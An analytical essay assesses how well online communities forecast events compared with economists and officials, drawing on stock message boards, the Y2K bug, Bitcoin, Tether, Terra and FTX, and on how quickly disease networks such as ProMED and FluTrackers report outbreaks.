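The boards offer far more forecasts to score, because posters constantly told each other what to buy. Robert Tumarkin, a business student at New York University, studied one of them, Raging Bull, in *Internet Message Board Activity and Market Efficiency*. He downloaded 181,633 messages about 73 internet companies, posted between April 1999 and February 2000. Posters could attach a rating from "strong buy" to "strong sell" to each message, and about a quarter of the messages carried a short-term rating. Tumarkin scored these from +2 to −2, and the average for a typical company was 1.56, between "buy" and "strong buy".

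He then found 293 days on which a company received unusually many messages, at least two standard deviations above its average for the previous five days. Posters had become more optimistic on 241 of them, and Tumarkin split these in half by the size of the increase. In the half with the larger increase, the share price had already beaten an index of internet stocks by 3.5 percent over the previous five days, and it beat the index by another 4.75 percent on the day itself. Over the next five days it fell behind the index by about 2 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Someone who read the posts that evening and bought the next morning would have gained nothing. Daily data can't show whether the posts moved the price on the day or followed it. In the published version, *News or Noise?* (2001), Tumarkin and Whitelaw concluded that market news drove the posts.

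Tumarkin also concluded that investors were valuing internet stocks reasonably. His data ended on 18 February 2000. The main internet index peaked the following month and had lost more than half its value by the end of 2001. His tests showed that posts didn't help predict the next few days' prices, but those prices could still have been far too high for a year. Neither the academic method nor the posters detected the bubble.

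Posters on stock message boards kept recommending shares as the market fell in 2000. *Is All That Talk Just Noise?* (Antweiler and Frank, 2004) analyzed more than 1.5 million messages from that year about 45 large companies, posted on Yahoo! Finance and Raging Bull. Antweiler and Frank sorted 1,000 messages by hand into buy, hold and sell, and used these to train software that classified the rest. An earlier draft of the paper reported that, throughout the year, posters were more optimistic about internet companies than about the older companies in the Dow Jones index. An index of internet stocks fell by more than 40 percent that year, and the Dow fell by about 5 percent.

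Busy boards did predict heavy trading and large price swings, even after the researchers controlled for Wall Street Journal articles. Their effect on returns was statistically significant but economically small, and it reversed a day later, as the economist Hal Varian noted in a column reprinted in Investment Executive's *Good stock advice or online noise?* (2004). The boards could therefore help readers anticipate that a share price was about to move, but were almost useless for predicting the direction.

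Over longer periods, heavily discussed stocks tended to do badly. For *Internet Stock Message Boards and Stock Returns* (2002), Antweiler and Frank collected more than 35 million Yahoo messages from 1999 to 2001. Each month they sorted companies into five groups by the number of messages in the previous month. They calculated what a dollar spread across each group would have earned and compared the results with 10,000 randomly chosen portfolios. The most discussed group did unusually badly over the three years, although it had been at or near the top until the middle of 2000.

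It is doubtful whether these posters count as experts. More than 40 percent of the messages in the 2000 sample came from usernames that posted only once. Optimists are also more likely to post, because small investors can easily buy a share but find it hard to bet against one. Before the big boards existed, investors swapped tips in newsgroups. *Internet Investment Advice* (Dewally, 2003) found more than seven recommendations to buy for every one to sell in these newsgroups, mostly for shares that had just risen sharply.

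Research on later sites has found a similar pattern for the market as a whole. Cookson, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured the mood of millions of investors' social media posts. When optimism was one standard deviation higher, the S&P 500's return over the next 20 days was 0.37 percentage points lower, because optimism tended to follow market rises that then reversed. For individual shares, *The Social Signal* (Cookson et al.) found that optimism predicted gains the next day, while heavy attention predicted losses.

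Very small companies are the main exception. *Online talk* found that posts about the most discussed shares on one site in 2005 and 2006 did predict the next day's returns, and most of those shares were in tiny companies that few people traded. But a few eager readers can move the price of such shares, so the posters may have caused the rise they predicted. Fraudulent posts can also raise prices. In April 1999, shares in PairGain Technologies rose 31 percent in a morning after someone posted a fake news story on a Yahoo board.

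### The year 2000 bug

Forecasts about the year 2000 bug, or Y2K, had a fixed deadline. Many older programs stored years as two digits. To calculate the age of someone born in 1965, such a program would subtract 65 from 99 in 1999 and get 34, but in 2000 it would subtract 65 from 00 and get −65. Fixing a program was simple in principle, but programmers first had to find every date in it. They also worried about the roughly 50 billion microchips built into medical devices, factories and transport systems. According to the New York Review of Books, it was nearly impossible to determine how many of these would fail.

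In the late 1990s programmers discussed repairs in newsgroups such as comp.software.year-2000, while other sites advised people to store food and leave the cities. Gary North, an American writer of investment newsletters, warned on his website that most of the world's mainframe computers would shut down or produce bad data at midnight on 1 January 2000. The best-known numerical forecast was made in 1998 by Edward Yardeni, a Wall Street economist at Deutsche Bank, who put the chance of a worldwide recession at 70 percent.

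Officials were less certain. In June 1998 Robert Bennett, who chaired a US Senate committee on the problem, said he didn't know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a major worldwide recession (FindLaw, *Year 2000 Report*). In its first report, early in 1999, his committee dismissed talk of the death of civilisation but called the problem "very real" (Baptist Press, *Y2K 'very real,' more effort needed to avert disruptions*). It also found that national emergency planning had only just begun. Local groups that wanted people to prepare welcomed the report. Stephen Balkam, who belonged to one in Washington, recommended it online as useful for quoting to sceptical journalists (Balkam, 1999). So the alarmed communities and the officials disagreed mainly about how bad the worst case was.

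Very little happened. Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* lists an American spy satellite that was out of action for a few days and minor trouble with a web browser. Phone networks also had trouble, but only because so many people called each other at midnight. According to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, Bennett said there had been more failures abroad than the press reported, because people were too embarrassed to mention them. Even so, the world economy grew by more than 4 percent in 2000. On the yes/no scale, Yardeni's forecast scores 0.49, about twice as bad as a forecast of 50 percent.

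It is much harder to settle whether the repairs prevented a disaster, because from the outside a prevented disaster looks the same as a false alarm. *The last word on Y2K* (Arthur, 2000) tells a parable about a town that paid a fortune to keep out rats at the turn of the year 1000. No rats came, and the town's leaders complained that they had wasted their money.

Russia, China and several African countries spent little on Y2K repairs and had few problems, and the research company IDC estimated that the world had spent $70 billion too much. Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald that the head of New Zealand's Y2K commission called this logic flawed, because those countries depended much less on computers. They also used much foreign software that its makers had already repaired. Small businesses in rich countries are a better comparison, since many of them did nothing. According to Quiggin's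 *Y2K*, an American evaluation judged the wider repair programme a success but concluded that small businesses had been right to wait and fix whatever broke. This suggests that small firms faced little danger, but it doesn't show what would have happened to banks, power companies and phone networks without repairs, since large old programs were more common there.

Some of the predictions can be judged without answering that question. North and many of the survivalists said that it was already too late and that collapse would come despite the repairs. They were wrong regardless of what the repairs achieved. Others said that serious failures would follow unless companies repaired their systems. They may have been right, but nobody can score their prediction, because companies did make the repairs.

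Economists might have narrowed the remaining uncertainty, but few studied the question. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, judged that most of the hundreds of billions of dollars spent on the bug had been unproductive or at least misdirected. Twenty-five years after the rollover, he wrote that hardly anyone had changed their mind, and that there was almost no serious peer-reviewed research on how dangerous the bug had been or whether other responses would have been cheaper.

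## Cryptocurrency cases: Bitcoin, Tether, Terra and FTX

Predictions about cryptocurrency are easier to check than predictions about Y2K, because coins have daily prices and an exchange that runs out of money stops paying its customers. A cryptocurrency is digital money that runs on a shared record of payments, usually with no bank in charge. Online communities built the industry and also included many of its harshest critics. A fair comparison of either group with economists and officials should count only predictions that have a date, name a specific outcome and give readers a way to check it, which excludes many of the famous ones.

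### Bitcoin on the cryptography mailing list

On 31 October 2008, someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto announced Bitcoin on a cryptography mailing list. Computers on the network bundle recent payments into blocks and compete to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power. The winner adds the next block to the shared record and receives new coins. An attacker would need more computing power than all the honest participants combined to reverse old payments.

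Three of the first four people to reply to Nakamoto's *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper* raised serious objections. On 2 November, James Donald (2008) argued that the system would not grow to the required size, because each computer would need to know about most past payments. Nakamoto answered that even Visa's 100 million payments a day would use only about $18 worth of bandwidth. John Levine pointed out that criminals already controlled networks of 100,000 or more hijacked computers, so they would have more computing power than the honest users. Ray Dillinger thought nobody would have a reason to pay anything for the coins.

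Donald was right about capacity. Bitcoin's main network handles about seven payments a second, while Visa averaged more than 1,100 in 2008. But he also thought the coins would need a very large payment network to have any value, and they became valuable without one. The attack Levine feared has not happened to Bitcoin, and Dillinger was wrong about the price. In January 2009 the astronomer Jonathan Thornburg wrote, in the thread under Nakamoto's *Bitcoin v0.1 released*, that no major government was likely to allow Bitcoin to operate on a large scale. China banned trading in 2021, but in January 2024 American regulators approved funds that hold bitcoin.

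Most of these cryptographers misjudged Bitcoin's prospects, although they were able people who understood the design. In *Bitcoin Is Worse Is Better* (2011), the essayist Gwern argued that all the parts had been available for years and that Nakamoto had combined them in a way that looked ugly to experts. Cryptographers could judge whether the design was elegant and secure, but they had no special knowledge of human behaviour that would help them predict whether strangers would want the coins.

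### A bet without a prediction

The fourth person to reply was Hal Finney, later the first person after Nakamoto to make a Bitcoin payment. He called Bitcoin a very promising idea. On 10 January 2009, he estimated what a coin would be worth if Bitcoin became the world's dominant payment system. He assumed that all the coins together would be worth as much as all household wealth, which he put at $100 trillion to $300 trillion, or about $10 million for each of 20 million coins. A coin then cost a few cents of computing time to produce, so the payoff would be something like 100 million to 1.

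Finney did not predict that this would happen. He asked whether the odds against it were really as long as 100 million to one. A buyer comes out ahead on average when

p > cost / payoff

where p is the chance of success. This is the same reasoning as the threshold for raising an alarm at a low probability. Someone who thought Bitcoin had a one in a million chance should have bought some, while also expecting to lose the money.

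Gwern made a similar calculation on LessWrong in early 2011, when a coin cost 91 cents. He gave Bitcoin between 0 and 0.1 percent of replacing a medium-sized national currency, which would make a coin worth $10,000 or more. To be careful, he used half of each figure, $5,000 and 0.05 percent, and concluded that a coin was worth $25. He had misplaced a decimal point, and the correct answer was $2.50. A coin was still a good buy at less than half that value, but a much less obvious one. Wei Dai, whose 1998 proposal for digital money Nakamoto had cited, replied that anyone who valued a coin at $25 should buy some, according to Bitcoin Archive's *Wei Dai clarifies his connection to Bitcoin and begins mining* (2011).

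Bitcoin passed $10,000 in late 2017 without replacing any currency. If we read Gwern's 0.05 percent as the probability that Bitcoin would reach that price, it scores 0.999 on the yes/no Brier scale, almost the worst possible. If we read it as the probability that Bitcoin would replace a currency, it scores almost perfectly. The advice to buy was excellent under either reading, so it can't be evidence that LessWrong predicted Bitcoin's success.

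### How many members bought

Scott Alexander used a December 2017 survey of his blog's readers to examine how much the community had gained in *A LessWrong Crypto Autopsy* (2018). Nine percent had made at least $1,000 from cryptocurrency. Among readers who had come to the blog from LessWrong, 15 percent had made that much and 3 percent had made more than $100,000. He gave the community a C and himself an F. He had agreed with the early posts and looked up how to buy bitcoin, but gave up when he found a lot of technical instructions.

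The survey recorded profits but didn't record purchases, so nobody knows how many members bought and then lost money or sold too soon. As a rough comparison, about 8 percent of American adults held any cryptocurrency, according to a poll reported in *41% of Americans Say They Won’t Ever Invest In Cryptocurrencies* (Shen, 2018). LessWrong readers did well by that comparison, but many of them were programmers, who heard about Bitcoin early and could handle the technical side. People who had made money may also have been more likely to answer the survey.

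A later LessWrong thread, *Less Wrong used to like Bitcoin before it was cool*, linked to seven earlier articles about Bitcoin on the site, and a post in January 2015 urged readers who could tolerate risk to buy it. Alexander thought the community had found the right answer but failed to act on it.

One reply to him countered that someone who accepts every argument for a tiny chance of a 5,000-fold gain would probably have lost money on several other schemes before Bitcoin and stopped. Buyers also had to hold on through crashes. The reply seems to have the stronger position unless somebody can list all the long shots that members recommended in those years. Alexander's survey covered only the one that paid off.

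### Economists and officials on Bitcoin

Professionals also disagreed with each other about Bitcoin's value. *Dissecting the stock to flow model for Bitcoin* (Morillon and Chacon, 2022) cites papers from 2013 and 2015 that put its fundamental value at or near zero, and others that put it well above zero. The paper also mentions that the investor Warren Buffett called Bitcoin "rat poison squared", an insult that can't be scored as a forecast.

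Kenneth Rogoff, a Harvard economist and former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, made a much clearer prediction in March 2018, when a bitcoin cost roughly $11,000. He told CNBC that a price of $100 in ten years was much more likely than $100,000. Bitcoin passed $100,000 in December 2024, and Rogoff publicly accepted in 2025 that he had been wrong.

On 30 November 2022, when Bitcoin traded near $17,000, two European Central Bank officials wrote on the bank's blog that it was having a last gasp before "the road to irrelevance". They gave no price or deadline. On 30 September 2026 a bitcoin was worth $83,621, about five times its price when they wrote.

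Economists who doubted that Bitcoin would work as everyday money have a better record. Few people buy groceries with it. Nakamoto imagined people using it to pay a website a few cents or to get a busy person to read their email, but those uses never became common either.

### The stock-to-flow model

In March 2019 an anonymous Dutch investor known as PlanB published *Modeling Bitcoin's Value with Scarcity*, whose forecasting model became the best known among Bitcoin's supporters. The model measured an asset's scarcity by dividing its existing stock by a year's production. Gold scored 62 and silver 22. Bitcoin, with 17.5 million coins and about 0.7 million more produced each year, scored 25. About every four years, a "halving" cuts the number of new coins per block in half, which doubles the score.

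PlanB fitted a line to 111 months of data and got

market value = e^14.6 × (stock-to-flow)^3.3

Doubling the score multiplies the value by 2^3.3, or nearly ten. After the May 2020 halving, the score would be 50 and the coins would be worth about $1 trillion, or $55,000 each. PlanB wrote that readers would know by 2020 or 2021 whether he was right. Bitcoin passed $55,000 in February 2021.

This specific prediction, made when the price was about $4,000, came true on time. It brought PlanB an audience of 1.6 million on Twitter. In June 2021 he promised to declare the model invalid if bitcoin was below $100,000 that December, according to Protos' *What's PlanC?* (2021). He also used a separate model to forecast $98,000 for November and $135,000 for December. Bitcoin ended the year at about $46,000.

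On 24 December PlanB wrote that the separate model had failed but that stock-to-flow was intact, and called his promise an "ill attempt to clarify" what it meant. FXStreet's *Bitcoin Stock-to-flow model invalidated as BTC closes 2021 below $100,000* (2022) reports that he asked for another two and a half years and expected a price between $50,000 and $200,000 through 2024. Bitcoin fell below $16,000 in November 2022. PlanB had also agreed on the Stephan Livera Podcast in 2019 that stock-to-flow implied a price of about $400,000 for the 2024 halving and $3 million for 2028. In September 2026 the price was about a fifth of $400,000.

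Readers could have spotted several problems in 2019:

- PlanB said the chance that the relationship was a coincidence was close to zero. That calculation treats the 111 months as separate pieces of evidence, but each month's price starts from the last one's. Only two halvings had happened by then.
- The score only ever rises over the long run, so the formula has no way to produce a lasting fall in price. Extended to the halving expected in 2032, it values all bitcoins at nearly $1,000 trillion, more than all the world's households own.
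- Everyone knows the production schedule in advance. If it mattered as much as PlanB thought, buyers would already have paid for the future scarcity.

Morillon and Chacon make the last point and add that the formula leaves out demand. The fitted line hardly changed when they calculated the score differently. Using only data available at the time, they then tested a strategy that bought bitcoin when its price was below the model's value and bet against it when the price was above. The strategy earned far less than buying and holding. Morningstar's *What is Bitcoin’s scarcity worth?* found that the slope of 3.3 did not hold up after four more years of data. The 2021 success now looks mostly like a correct guess that the price would rise a lot.

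### Tether

Tether's token, USDT, is a stablecoin, designed to stay at a price of one dollar. Traders use it like cash between other trades. Tether promised that it held a dollar, or the equivalent in another national currency, for each token. From 2017, an anonymous blogger called Bitfinex'ed, among others, disputed this. They argued that Tether and its sister company, the exchange Bitfinex, were using unbacked tokens to push up the price of bitcoin. Many online critics concluded that Tether would collapse and take the cryptocurrency market with it.

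The critics were right about the reserves. New York's attorney general banned Tether and Bitfinex from operating in the state in 2021 (Lambert, 2021, *CFTC Fines Tether, Bitfinex*). That October the CFTC (2021), the American regulator of futures markets, fined Tether $41 million after finding that it had held enough ordinary money to cover its tokens on only 27.6 percent of days in a 26-month sample from 2016 to 2018. Bitfinex had also moved more than $382 million into Tether's account before an accounting firm checked the reserves on a date Tether had chosen in advance. Tether paid the fine but maintained that its tokens had always been fully backed, though not always in cash (Blockworks, *Tether Settles with CFTC for $42.5M*). Anonymous bloggers were about four years ahead of the CFTC on the reserves.

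They were wrong about the collapse. For Tether to collapse, it had to be short of dollars, and enough holders had to demand their money at once, before it could fill the gap. Tether can cover a shortfall from its earnings because it invests the money it receives, mainly in US government debt, and pays its ordinary token holders no interest. A run did come after Terra failed in May 2022. USDT briefly traded at about 95 cents, and over the next two months Tether paid out roughly $17 billion of about $83 billion to holders who cashed in their tokens.

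Few critics gave a date or a probability, so we can only work out what different levels of confidence would have implied. Someone who gave Tether a 20 percent chance of collapsing in each year from 2018 to 2025 implied a 17 percent chance (0.8⁸) that it would survive all eight. Tether did survive, but that person may have been unlucky. Someone who gave 50 percent a year implied a survival chance of about 0.4 percent, and was almost certainly far too confident.

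Tether is now much larger and apparently solvent. It reported assets of $191.45 billion against liabilities of $183.5 billion on 30 September 2026, a surplus of $7.95 billion (NewsBTC's *Tether Reports $1.5B Q3 Profit as Excess USDT Reserves Near $8B* (2026)). In August it announced its first full independent audit, after years of promises (Kharif's *Crypto firm Tether says KPMG completes long-promised audit* (2026)).

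Tether's surplus is only about 4 percent of what it owes. *Tether第三季淨營業利潤15億美元 超額儲備近倍增至79.5億美元* (蕃新聞, 2026) reports that the reserves include $19.08 billion of gold and $8.37 billion of bitcoin. A 29 percent fall in both would erase the surplus if nothing else changed. The September figures also describe a single day, the same weakness that Tether exploited years ago. *Tether Made $1.5 Billion in Q3 and Doubled Its Reserve Cushion* (Daodu, 2026) lists new federal rules and a rival stablecoin with a credit rating as further tests. Even if Tether collapsed in 2027, the 2017 warnings would not have been accurate forecasts, because most of those critics did not expect the company to last another ten years.

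### Terra

TerraUSD was a stablecoin with a different design. Its holders could always exchange one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of a second coin, LUNA, which the system created on demand. If TerraUSD slipped to 98 cents, a trader could buy it, exchange it for a dollar's worth of LUNA and make two cents. Such purchases pushed the price back up.

The arrangement works only while people want LUNA. Exchanging a billion TerraUSD creates 12.5 million LUNA when the price is $80 a coin, but a billion when it is $1. The new coins push the price down further, so the next exchange creates even more. Most TerraUSD sat in a lending scheme called Anchor that paid nearly 20 percent a year, and holders had little reason to keep their coins if those payments stopped. On 7 May 2022, large withdrawals began. Within a week, LUNA fell from about $80 to a fraction of a cent, and its supply grew from about 350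 million coins to more than 6 trillion. Investors lost around $40 billion.

Several people had described this in advance:

- In July 2021 the economist Frances Coppola argued on Twitter that such incentives stop working when holders panic. Do Kwon, Terra's co-founder, replied that he didn't debate the poor.
- Ryan Clements, a Canadian law professor, published a paper that year on stablecoins of this type called *Built to Fail*.
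- In November 2021 a trader using the name Freddie Raynolds set out on Twitter, step by step, how someone with enough money could break the link to the dollar.
- In March 2022 two anonymous traders, Algod and GCR, bet Kwon $1 million and $10 million that LUNA would be worth less than $88 a year later. Another trader held the stakes.

The bets are the best evidence because their terms were public and the bettors stood to lose a lot. But they were bets on a lower price, which could have come from an ordinary fall in the market. Coppola, Clements and Raynolds explained the mechanism correctly but gave no date. Earlier coins of this type had also failed, including Iron Finance's in June 2021, so a forecaster who looked only at the base rate would have been worried.

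Professional investors backed Terra. In February 2022 the trading firms Jump Crypto and Three Arrows Capital led a $1 billion purchase of LUNA to support it, and LUNA reached a record of about $119 in April. American regulators had published a report on stablecoins in November 2021, but it concentrated on coins with reserves, like Tether's. Terra's online fans, who called themselves Lunatics, were among the most confident. They had some reason for confidence, because TerraUSD had fallen to about 92 cents in May 2021 and recovered. The Securities and Exchange Commission later alleged that a trading firm had secretly bought large amounts of TerraUSD to rescue it. Terra's co-founder, Do Kwon, pleaded guilty to fraud in 2025.

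### FTX

Terra's design was public, but FTX's problem was hidden in its private accounts. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, who also owned a trading firm, Alameda Research. Alameda had been spending FTX customers' deposits. On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's assets consisted of FTT, a token that FTX had created. Two days later the blog Dirty Bubble Media asked whether Alameda was insolvent. On 6 November the head of the rival exchange Binance announced that it would sell its FTT. FTX stopped paying withdrawals on 8 November and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, owing customers about $8 billion.

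The blog was right and specific four days before withdrawals stopped, which gave readers enough time to get their money out. But its author was working from a leaked balance sheet that a professional reporter had published.

Earlier warnings were vaguer or concerned other problems. The short seller Marc Cohodes publicly questioned FTX's business in 2022. In April of that year, Bankman-Fried explained a common way of making money from new tokens to the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, who told him it sounded like a Ponzi business. Levine was talking about the tokens rather than FTX's accounts. In August, the agency that insures American bank deposits ordered FTX's American branch to stop making misleading claims about deposit insurance. This was a correct criticism by an institution, but it was unrelated to the missing money.

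Investors had valued FTX at $32 billion in January 2022. The venture capital firm Sequoia lost about $214 million, and a Canadian teachers' pension fund lost $95 million. Traders didn't foresee the collapse either. FTX's token, FTT, traded at about $25 at the end of October and fell below $6 within two days of Binance's announcement. A token's price doesn't directly measure the probability of failure, but traders who had seen a serious risk would have sold much earlier.

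Effective altruists had close ties to Bankman-Fried. He was one of the movement's largest donors, and well-known members ran his charitable fund, which in September 2022 offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its forecasts. *Time* reported in 2023 that former Alameda colleagues had warned some of the movement's leaders about his honesty and record-keeping in 2018 and 2019. These warnings were private and came before most of the fraud. They did not predict what happened, but they could have justified more caution about his money. The community included many skilled forecasters, but they had little incentive to ask whether he was solvent, since he was paying for their work.

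### Predictions that meet the rule

Five of the predictions above had a date, a specific outcome and a way to check it.

| Date | Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Rogoff, economist | Bitcoin much likelier to be $100 than $100,000 in ten years | Wrong so far: passed $100,000 in December 2024 |
| March 2019 | PlanB, online | About $55,000 after the 2020 halving, by 2021 | Right: passed $55,000 in February 2021 |
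| June 2021 | PlanB, online | At least $100,000 in December 2021 | Wrong: about $46,000 at year end |
| December 2021 | PlanB, online | Between $50,000 and $200,000 through 2024 | Wrong: below $16,000 in November 2022 |
| March 2022 | Algod and GCR, online | LUNA below $88 a year later | Right: almost worthless by mid-May 2022 |

The online forecasters in the table were right twice and wrong twice. One man made three of those four forecasts, and the table includes only one economist, so it can't show whether communities or economists forecast better.

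## How quickly informal disease networks report outbreaks

Disease outbreaks allow a fairer comparison than Terra and FTX, where people remember the warnings because both collapsed. The WHO has published a running list of outbreaks since 1996, and several informal networks keep dated archives, so researchers can check who reported first for hundreds of outbreaks.

### How the networks work

ProMED, the Program for Monitoring Emerging Diseases, began in 1994 as an email list with 40 subscribers. By 2001 it had more than 20,000 in over 160 countries, and volunteer moderators ran it on very little money, according to Woodall and Calisher (2001) in *ProMED-mail*. Anyone can send in a report, and most reports are newspaper articles. Specialists screen them, add comments and post about seven a day, according to *Landscape of international event-based biosurveillance*. When the moderators can't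 identify a disease, they publish a "request for information" to readers. ProMED has no official mandate, but many of the people who run it are professionals. It has 50 subject experts in 35 countries, according to *Changing epidemiology of Listeria monocytogenes outbreaks, sporadic cases, and recalls globally*.

HealthMap relies mainly on software to collect news and official reports in 15 languages and sort them by disease and place. Canada's public health agency runs a similar service, the Global Public Health Intelligence Network, so institutions also scan the news.

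FluTrackers is much closer to an ordinary forum. Since 2006, its volunteers have searched for, translated and posted foreign news about diseases. Its founder, Sharon Sanders, says disease tracking is not her profession. By her count in FluTrackers' *Dear Media*, the forum had published about 1,300 posts on the new virus by early February 2020, while ProMED had published about 45. FluTrackers readers were less likely to miss something but had far more to read.

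### 30 and 31 December 2019

The first international alerts about COVID came from these networks. The table combines the time stamps on their posts with the chronology in the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*. Wuhan is 13 hours ahead of New York, so a ProMED post stamped 30 December could quote news from the 31st.

| Wuhan time | New York time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December, evening | 30 December, morning | The city's health commission's urgent notice about unexplained pneumonia spreads online |
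| 31 December, about 9.30 am | 30 December, about 8.30 pm | A contributor emails Marjorie Pollack, ProMED's deputy editor |
| 31 December, 12.01 pm | 30 December, 11.01 pm | A Chinese news site reports 27 cases, citing sources in the provincial government |
| 31 December, 12.59 pm | 30 December, 11.59 pm | ProMED publishes its alert |
| 31 December, 1.35 pm | 31 December, 12.35 am | FluTrackers starts its thread |
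| 31 December, 7.06 pm | 31 December, 6.06 am | Hong Kong's health department publishes a statement |

Wuhan doctors, including the ophthalmologist Li Wenliang, were also discussing the cases in chat groups on 30 December. The email to Pollack described a post about the leaked notice on Weibo, a Chinese social network, according to the French-language site Pieuvre.ca. She published ProMED's *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019) about three hours later, using machine translations of two Chinese news reports. For one report, a journalist had called the health commission's hotline and confirmed that the notice was genuine.

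Sanders disputes ProMED's claim to have been first. She finds its time stamp of 11:59 p.m. suspiciously convenient and points out that FluTrackers can't choose the times on its own posts. The 36 minutes between the two networks' posts hardly matter, because Chinese news sites had already published the main facts. The first post in FluTrackers' *China* (2019) passed on a report by Chinese state television. The networks contributed by noticing the news, translating it and sending it to people abroad who knew what it might mean.

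The WHO's headquarters in Geneva saw the ProMED post on 31 December and told its China office to ask for verification. The WHO published its first public report on 5 January, six days after the date on ProMED's post. ProMED's lead over other institutions was much shorter. Hong Kong issued a statement about six hours after the post, and Taiwan's disease agency said the same day that it was sending staff aboard flights from Wuhan to check passengers.

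The alert reported 27 patients, seven of them seriously ill. The moderator thought the social media talk resembled the early rumours of SARS, the coronavirus that spread from China in 2003, and asked whether anyone had tested for influenza, SARS or legionnaires' disease. She did not say how far the illness might spread. She also praised the local government's openness, a day or two before the authorities announced they had punished eight people for spreading rumours about the pneumonia.

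### Measuring the delay

In *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (2010), Emily Chan and colleagues estimated how long it took to discover and publicly report 281 outbreaks from the WHO's list between 1996 and 2009. Counting from when the first patient fell ill or saw a doctor, the median time was 23 days to discovery and 32 days to the first public report. The rate of discovery improved by about 7.3 percent a year (with an uncertainty range of 3.8 to 11 percent), and the rate of public reporting by 6.2 percent (2.8 to 9.6 percent).

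*Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) added five more years of data, for a total of 347 outbreaks. The median time for doctors and officials to discover an outbreak had fallen to 20 days, but the median time to a public report was still 32 days, and the yearly improvement in public reporting had dropped to 2.5 percent.

Informal networks are most useful when some people already know about an outbreak but the public doesn't. In the least democratic quarter of countries, the median outbreak took 10 days to discover and 32.5 days to reach the public, compared with 17 and 23 days in the most democratic quarter. Some of the countries in between were slowest at both, so government secrecy is only part of the explanation.

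SARS is the classic example of official delay. According to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*, China reported 300 cases to the WHO on 11 February 2003 and later acknowledged that the outbreak had begun 87 days earlier, on 16 November 2002. ProMED was the first public network to provide information on SARS, according to *Beyond early warning*. The earliest SARS post listed at the end of ProMED's December 2019 alert is a request for information about pneumonia in Guangdong province, dated 10 February 2003. That was one day before China's report and twelve weeks after the outbreak began.

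The most direct comparison of governmental and nongovernmental sources is *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* (Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues, 2012), which used ProMED's archive to identify who first made each outbreak on the WHO's list public. Of the 266 outbreaks left after excluding those with missing information, governmental sources were first to report 163 (61 percent) and nongovernmental sources 103 (39 percent). An earlier estimate had put the informal share at 65 percent.

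| Median days from start to first public report | Government first | Others first |
|---|---|---|
| All outbreaks | 33 | 23 |
| Before SARS | 39.5 | 29 |
| After SARS | 29 | 21.5 |
| Africa | 37 | 31 |
| Western Pacific | 26 | 18 |

The ten-day difference could be due to chance (p = 0.2). After adjusting for region and for whether the outbreak came before or after SARS, Mondor and colleagues found that delays were about 5 percent shorter for nongovernmental reports, with an uncertainty range from 23 percent shorter to 18 percent longer. They attributed the lack of a clear difference to the small sample. That explanation is partly convincing, because nongovernmental sources had the shorter median delay in all six regions, which would happen only about once in 64 times if there were no real difference. But the adjusted estimate is also close to zero, perhaps because it depends on average delays,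 which a few very late reports can raise a lot.

A more serious problem is that the two columns describe different outbreaks, so the study doesn't show that a newspaper or forum reported the same outbreak ten days before a health ministry. Journalists may hear sooner about certain kinds of outbreak, such as those in cities. The nongovernmental group also included charities, individuals and ProMED's own requests for information, so we can learn little from it about online communities in particular.

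*Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* compares when ProMED and the WHO reported the same outbreaks of bird flu and the 2009 pandemic flu. Across 322 reports, ProMED published an average of 4.1 days earlier, with individual gaps ranging from 54 days ahead to 37 days behind. The standard deviation was 8 days, so the average is probably accurate to within a day if the reports are independent. This is the best evidence that an informal network is usually faster than the WHO. It doesn't show that the network is faster than governments, because ProMED also carries official announcements and can beat the WHO by repeating what a health ministry has just said.

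American data suggest that doctors and laboratories are the fastest sources. MDedge's *Widespread infection outbreaks pose biggest detection challenge* (2013) reports an analysis by Heather Allen of 101 outbreaks in people and animals between 1998 and 2008. The average delay was about 10 days when a doctor, vet or laboratory made the first report, and 29 days when a state agency did. Agencies may have been slower because they were left with outbreaks that are harder to detect, such as those caused by contaminated food sold across the country, which produce a few scattered patients at a time. Two salmonella outbreaks took 251 and 492 days to detect.

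### False alarms and the size of an outbreak

All the studies that compare informal networks with official sources start from outbreaks that the WHO listed, so they leave out false alarms. The WHO's list is also incomplete. *The WHO Disease Outbreak News during the Covid-19 pandemic* (Weets, Carlson and colleagues, 2024) notes that the list reflects the organisation's priorities and its member states' concerns as well as the outbreaks themselves.

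ProMED published roughly 22 items for each one on the WHO's list, so its readers had much more to sift through. Its seven posts a day come to about 2,500 a year, while the WHO's list carried 2,789 reports in the 24 years to the end of 2019, or about 116 a year. Many ProMED posts are updates or concern animals, and some describe real outbreaks that the WHO left out, so the ratio is not a false-alarm rate. The moderators had also discarded an unknown number of weaker reports.

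The reports most like the Wuhan alert are those about undiagnosed diseases. Rolland, Lazarus and colleagues (2020), in *Early Detection of Public Health Emergencies of International Concern*, found 371 of them in ProMED between 2007 and 2018, about 31 a year. Only 34 percent later received a diagnosis. Some of the rest may have been real outbreaks that ended before anyone identified the cause. But the WHO declared only four international emergencies in those twelve years, over H1N1 flu, polio, Ebola and Zika. Even if each had started as an undiagnosed report, about one report in 90 would have led to an emergency.

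That base rate would have given the Wuhan alert about a 1 percent chance of leading to an international emergency. A reader could reasonably have estimated a higher chance, because 27 pneumonia patients linked to one market is a large cluster and SARS had also started in China. But ProMED's alert lacked the information needed to settle the question, most importantly whether the disease spread easily between people. Hong Kong's statement that evening reported no obvious sign that it did.

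The 2009 flu pandemic shows the same difference between noticing an outbreak and predicting its size. By one FluTrackers member's account, the forum began collecting reports of unusual pneumonia in Mexico on 17 April, four days before the CDC identified two swine flu cases in California. *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference* concludes that faster testing could have brought global alerts forward by about a week, to 18 April. The virus had already spread through Mexico and the United States by then, helped by Easter travel. No single finding looked exceptional at the time because the normal flu season was just ending.

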